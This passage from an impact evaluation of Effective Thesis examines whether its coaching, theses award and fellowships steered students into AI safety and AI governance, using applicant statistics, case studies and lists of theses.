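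## How far did it steer students into AI safety and AI governance?

Technical AI safety attracted more applicants to Effective Thesis in 2019 than any other field. But the three students whose paths into the field are described in any detail were all interested in it before they asked for help. More of the organisation's best cases were in AI governance, though little is known about how those students entered the field.

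### What applicants wanted to study

The two graduates Janku and Kulveit interviewed in 2018 had both written their theses on AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field. They said Effective Thesis had helped them realise that they could write a dissertation on such a subject and find a specific problem to work on, but they had also taken advice elsewhere.

Effective Thesis knew the research interests of 79 of its 173 applicants in 2019. Sixteen were interested in technical AI safety, 15 in animal welfare, 13 in AI governance and 12 in global priorities research. No other field had more than six. In the best cases, though, most students were interested in global priorities research or animal welfare.

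In July 2021, Effective Thesis compared the fields of its 36 best cases with those of its applicants. It published only percentages, so the student numbers below are calculated from those percentages and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Field | Best cases | Share of best cases | Share of 2020 applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global priorities research | 10 | 28% | 11% | 7% |
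| AI governance/policy | 5 | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 4 | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| Biosecurity | 3 | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Institutional decision-making | 2 | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| AI safety/governance | 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |

A student writing about AI regulation could fit under either AI label, and the evaluation does not explain how staff chose between them, so it is safer to add the two together. That gives six of the 36 best cases, or 17%, which is below the 23% of 2020 applicants with an AI label but slightly above the 15% of all applicants. The comparison with all applicants is fairer, because the 36 students applied at various times between July 2017 and January 2021.

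Even so, it makes the AI results look better than they were. The six fields in the table cover about 70% of best cases but only 34% of all applicants, probably because many applicants had no recorded interest. Almost any field would therefore look over-represented among the best cases. Within these six fields, AI accounts for about 44% of applicants but only six of the 25 best cases, or 24%. Global priorities research accounts for about 21% of applicants and 40% of best cases.

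There are so few students that most of this gap might not exist if staff had judged a handful of cases differently. The 2020 report shows a similar pattern, but it adds little evidence because 25 of the 36 cases were already on the list by then.

Interest in AI probably grew after 2020. Effective Thesis (2022) reported a noticeable rise in coaching applicants with a background in computer science, who had made up 6% of applicants in 2020, though some of them may have wanted to work on problems other than AI.

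### Redirecting students and supporting them

Coaching can change what students work on or support them in work they have already chosen. Effective Thesis was founded mainly to redirect people. In a comment on its 2019 update, Janků said he usually gave the organisation less credit for helping with a student's own topic, as he did for career advice.

One student applied for help with a master's thesis in mathematics. He already planned to work on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend, but could not find a suitable supervisor at his university. Effective Thesis put him in touch with a coach, who became his supervisor. He later co-authored a paper on alignment under the coach's guidance, and by 2020 he was applying for PhD programmes to continue in AI safety.

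This was support rather than redirection, but it may have mattered as much. Without a supervisor, the student might have had to write about something else, which would have left him with less to show a PhD programme. Janků did not estimate how likely that was. The student also got far more help than the usual one-hour call, and his case is better evidence for the value of finding a willing supervisor than for the value of coaching.

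The 2022 report describes a master's student in mathematical logic and computer science who was interested in alignment before the coaching, but felt encouraged to pursue it after learning that there was "a very supportive community out there". The coach suggested applying to PIBBSS, and the student got a place. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, its three-month summer fellowship pairs researchers from fields that study complex and intelligent behaviour with mentors in AI alignment. Most fellows have a PhD or are working toward one, so a master's student who got in was probably already a strong candidate.

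The student rated Effective Thesis 10 out of 10 for both career advice and finding research opportunities, and gave an 80% chance of not getting either benefit elsewhere. The student rated it eight for new contacts, with a 90% chance of not getting them elsewhere. The coach's suggestion is a plausible reason why the student applied to PIBBSS that year. But the student did not estimate the chance of going into alignment without Effective Thesis, which could have been high for someone already interested in the field.

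Stephen Casper gave a similar account in an interview with Effective Thesis when he was a second-year PhD student in technical AI safety at MIT. He said he was already interested in attacks on neural networks when he began his undergraduate thesis. He wrote it on adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one AI agent learns by trial and error how to make another fail. He most valued being introduced to several researchers, whom he later asked to comment on his proposal and drafts. He had chosen the topic partly to follow up earlier safety research, which also gave him people to contact.

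Other groups refer students to Effective Thesis. Durham AI Safety's *AI Safety Project Support*, a guide for students who want to start a project, lists it as a source of free advice and mentoring.

The clearest redirections happened in other fields. One philosophy undergraduate took her topic from the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which she found on the Effective Thesis website. Effective Thesis then introduced her to a researcher at the institute, who commented on her idea. She said she would otherwise have picked a topic based on where she could get the best grade. The law student who first heard of EA through Effective Thesis came closest to AI governance. His thesis examined how the European Union's data protection law influenced China's policies, a subject that overlaps with AI governance, but he hoped to become a law professor and did not describe a plan to specialise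 in AI. The Sydney mathematician tried AI safety during her coaching and decided against it.

Students may be harder to redirect into technical AI safety. A philosophy student can start on a question from a published agenda with the skills she already has, but a student without machine learning experience has to gain it first. Casper had that experience and still thought he would have benefited from spending weeks or months reading perhaps 50 papers before starting his thesis. A coach can recommend those papers in an hour, but a student with a deadline may not have time to read them. AI governance has fewer technical barriers for students of politics or law, which may be one reason it had more best cases.

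### Theses on AI

Effective Thesis' *Finished Theses* lists 29 theses by students it coached. Four have the label "AI safety and policy":

- Casper's, on adversarial reinforcement learning.
- Lara Lawniczak's, in sociology, on whether there are universal values that researchers could align AI with.
- Brandon Perry's, in political science, on the international governance of AI.
- Jamie Bernardi's, on a way of training image-analysis models with less certain labels.

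Two more theses deal with AI under other labels. Jia Yuan's is about governing autonomous weapons, and Tao Burga's is about AI in nuclear command and control. That brings the total to six of 29 theses (21%), but only Casper's and Bernardi's are clearly technical. Bernardi's is less closely connected to safety than Casper's, and Effective Thesis's success stories page features the other three "AI safety and policy" theses but not his.

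An older version of Effective Thesis's list has 30 theses in progress, including nine on animal welfare and three on AI safety. The AI theses were about using information theory to interpret neural networks, learning an agent's goals from its behaviour, and detecting when a reinforcement learning system meets an unfamiliar situation. Bernardi was writing the first, so he either changed topic or later published a different thesis. The other two are not listed among the finished theses.

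Three of 30 is 10%, about half the 20% of 2019 applicants (16 of 79) who were interested in technical AI safety. Animal welfare's share rose, from 19% of known interests to 30% of theses in progress. Students interested in AI may have failed more often to find a topic or supervisor, as the mathematics student nearly did, or they may have been less willing to appear on the page. Of the 17 coached students who entered the 2022 award, only six had published a thesis there, so both lists probably leave out many people.

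### Why so few AI theses entered the award

Janků found that disproportionately few of the 35 entries for the 2022 Exceptional Research Award, too, concerned the future of AI or biosecurity, relative to the priorities of EA leaders. He suggested four possible reasons.

AI students may have preferred prizes in their own field, though also entering the Effective Thesis award would have taken little extra work, since it accepted theses already submitted to a university. Philosophy students were the largest group of entrants in 2022, even though they had another possible prize, which Forethought, a foundation for global priorities research, had launched for undergraduate theses in 2018. A rival prize would matter more if AI students had heard of it but not of Effective Thesis.

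A $1,000 prize from a small nonprofit may not attract a computer scientist who hopes to publish at a major conference. This could explain why AI students in particular stayed away, but Effective Thesis had no evidence from students who chose not to enter. Weak publicity could also have kept them away. More than half of the entrants had already used one of Effective Thesis's services, so students outside its usual audience may not have known about the award.

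People in biosecurity had told Janků that their field needed to carry out existing ideas more than it needed new ones. He offered no similar evidence for AI. Casper said AI safety research has plenty of unanswered questions, and in August 2024 Effective Thesis (2024) was building a database of such questions for students. One is whether open-source AI is more like ordinary software or nuclear weapons. Most students have to write a thesis whether or not their field needs new ideas.

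The explanation that AI safety work is published outside universities has the most support, but only for part of the field. Casper said that much of the new conceptual work on AI safety was appearing on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss ideas. Many people who do this work have no computer science degree, and some of their best work may never become a thesis. But he also said that most computer science graduate students who work on safety do experiments with neural networks. They still have to submit a thesis, so the award should have been open to them.

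The comparison with EA leaders also makes the shortage look more surprising than it was, because leaders can consider AI the most important problem long before many students are able to write a thesis on it. The lists of coached students' theses suggest that relatively few were writing one. If AI had made up 14% of the entries, the share of "AI safety and policy" theses on the later list, the award would have received about five AI entries.

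Janků planned in-depth interviews with aspiring researchers in the under-represented fields. Effective Thesis appears not to have published any results from them.

### AI projects in the fellowships

The fellowships avoid one problem the mathematics student had, because each project comes with a mentor. In 2025, three of the six projects Effective Thesis offered were on AI: coordination on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, the geopolitics of AI governance, and the regulation of semiconductors. The mentors came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in California; the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington; and Uppsala University in Sweden. Of the other three projects, two were on preventing violence and one was on evaluating research.

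All three AI projects were about governance. They accounted for half of the places on offer, a much larger share than AI had among the theses, but this reflects which mentors Effective Thesis recruited. A student who picks one of these projects may already have planned to work on AI governance. To tell whether the fellowship redirected anyone, staff would need to ask applicants what they intended to write about before they saw the list of projects.

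Effective Thesis also offers some help with technical work. It says that Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, advises students in mathematics and computer science. In autumn 2025 it advertised an accelerator group on AI safety in Southeast Asia.

For 2026, Effective Thesis featured fellowship projects in four areas: AI safety, global health, animal welfare and mental health. Its fellowship page lists strategies for AI governance advocacy and tests of AI alignment techniques as example research topics. The page also names 21 current fellows. None has a listed degree in computer science, but two study mathematics and several study international relations or global governance. Their degrees don't show which projects they chose, so a mathematics student could well be working on alignment.

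Effective Thesis appears to have published no results from either year's AI projects, such as finished theses, whether the mentors' organisations used the research, or what jobs fellows later took. The 2025 fellows could have submitted their theses by now, but fellows who started in July 2026 may not have to submit theirs until 2027.
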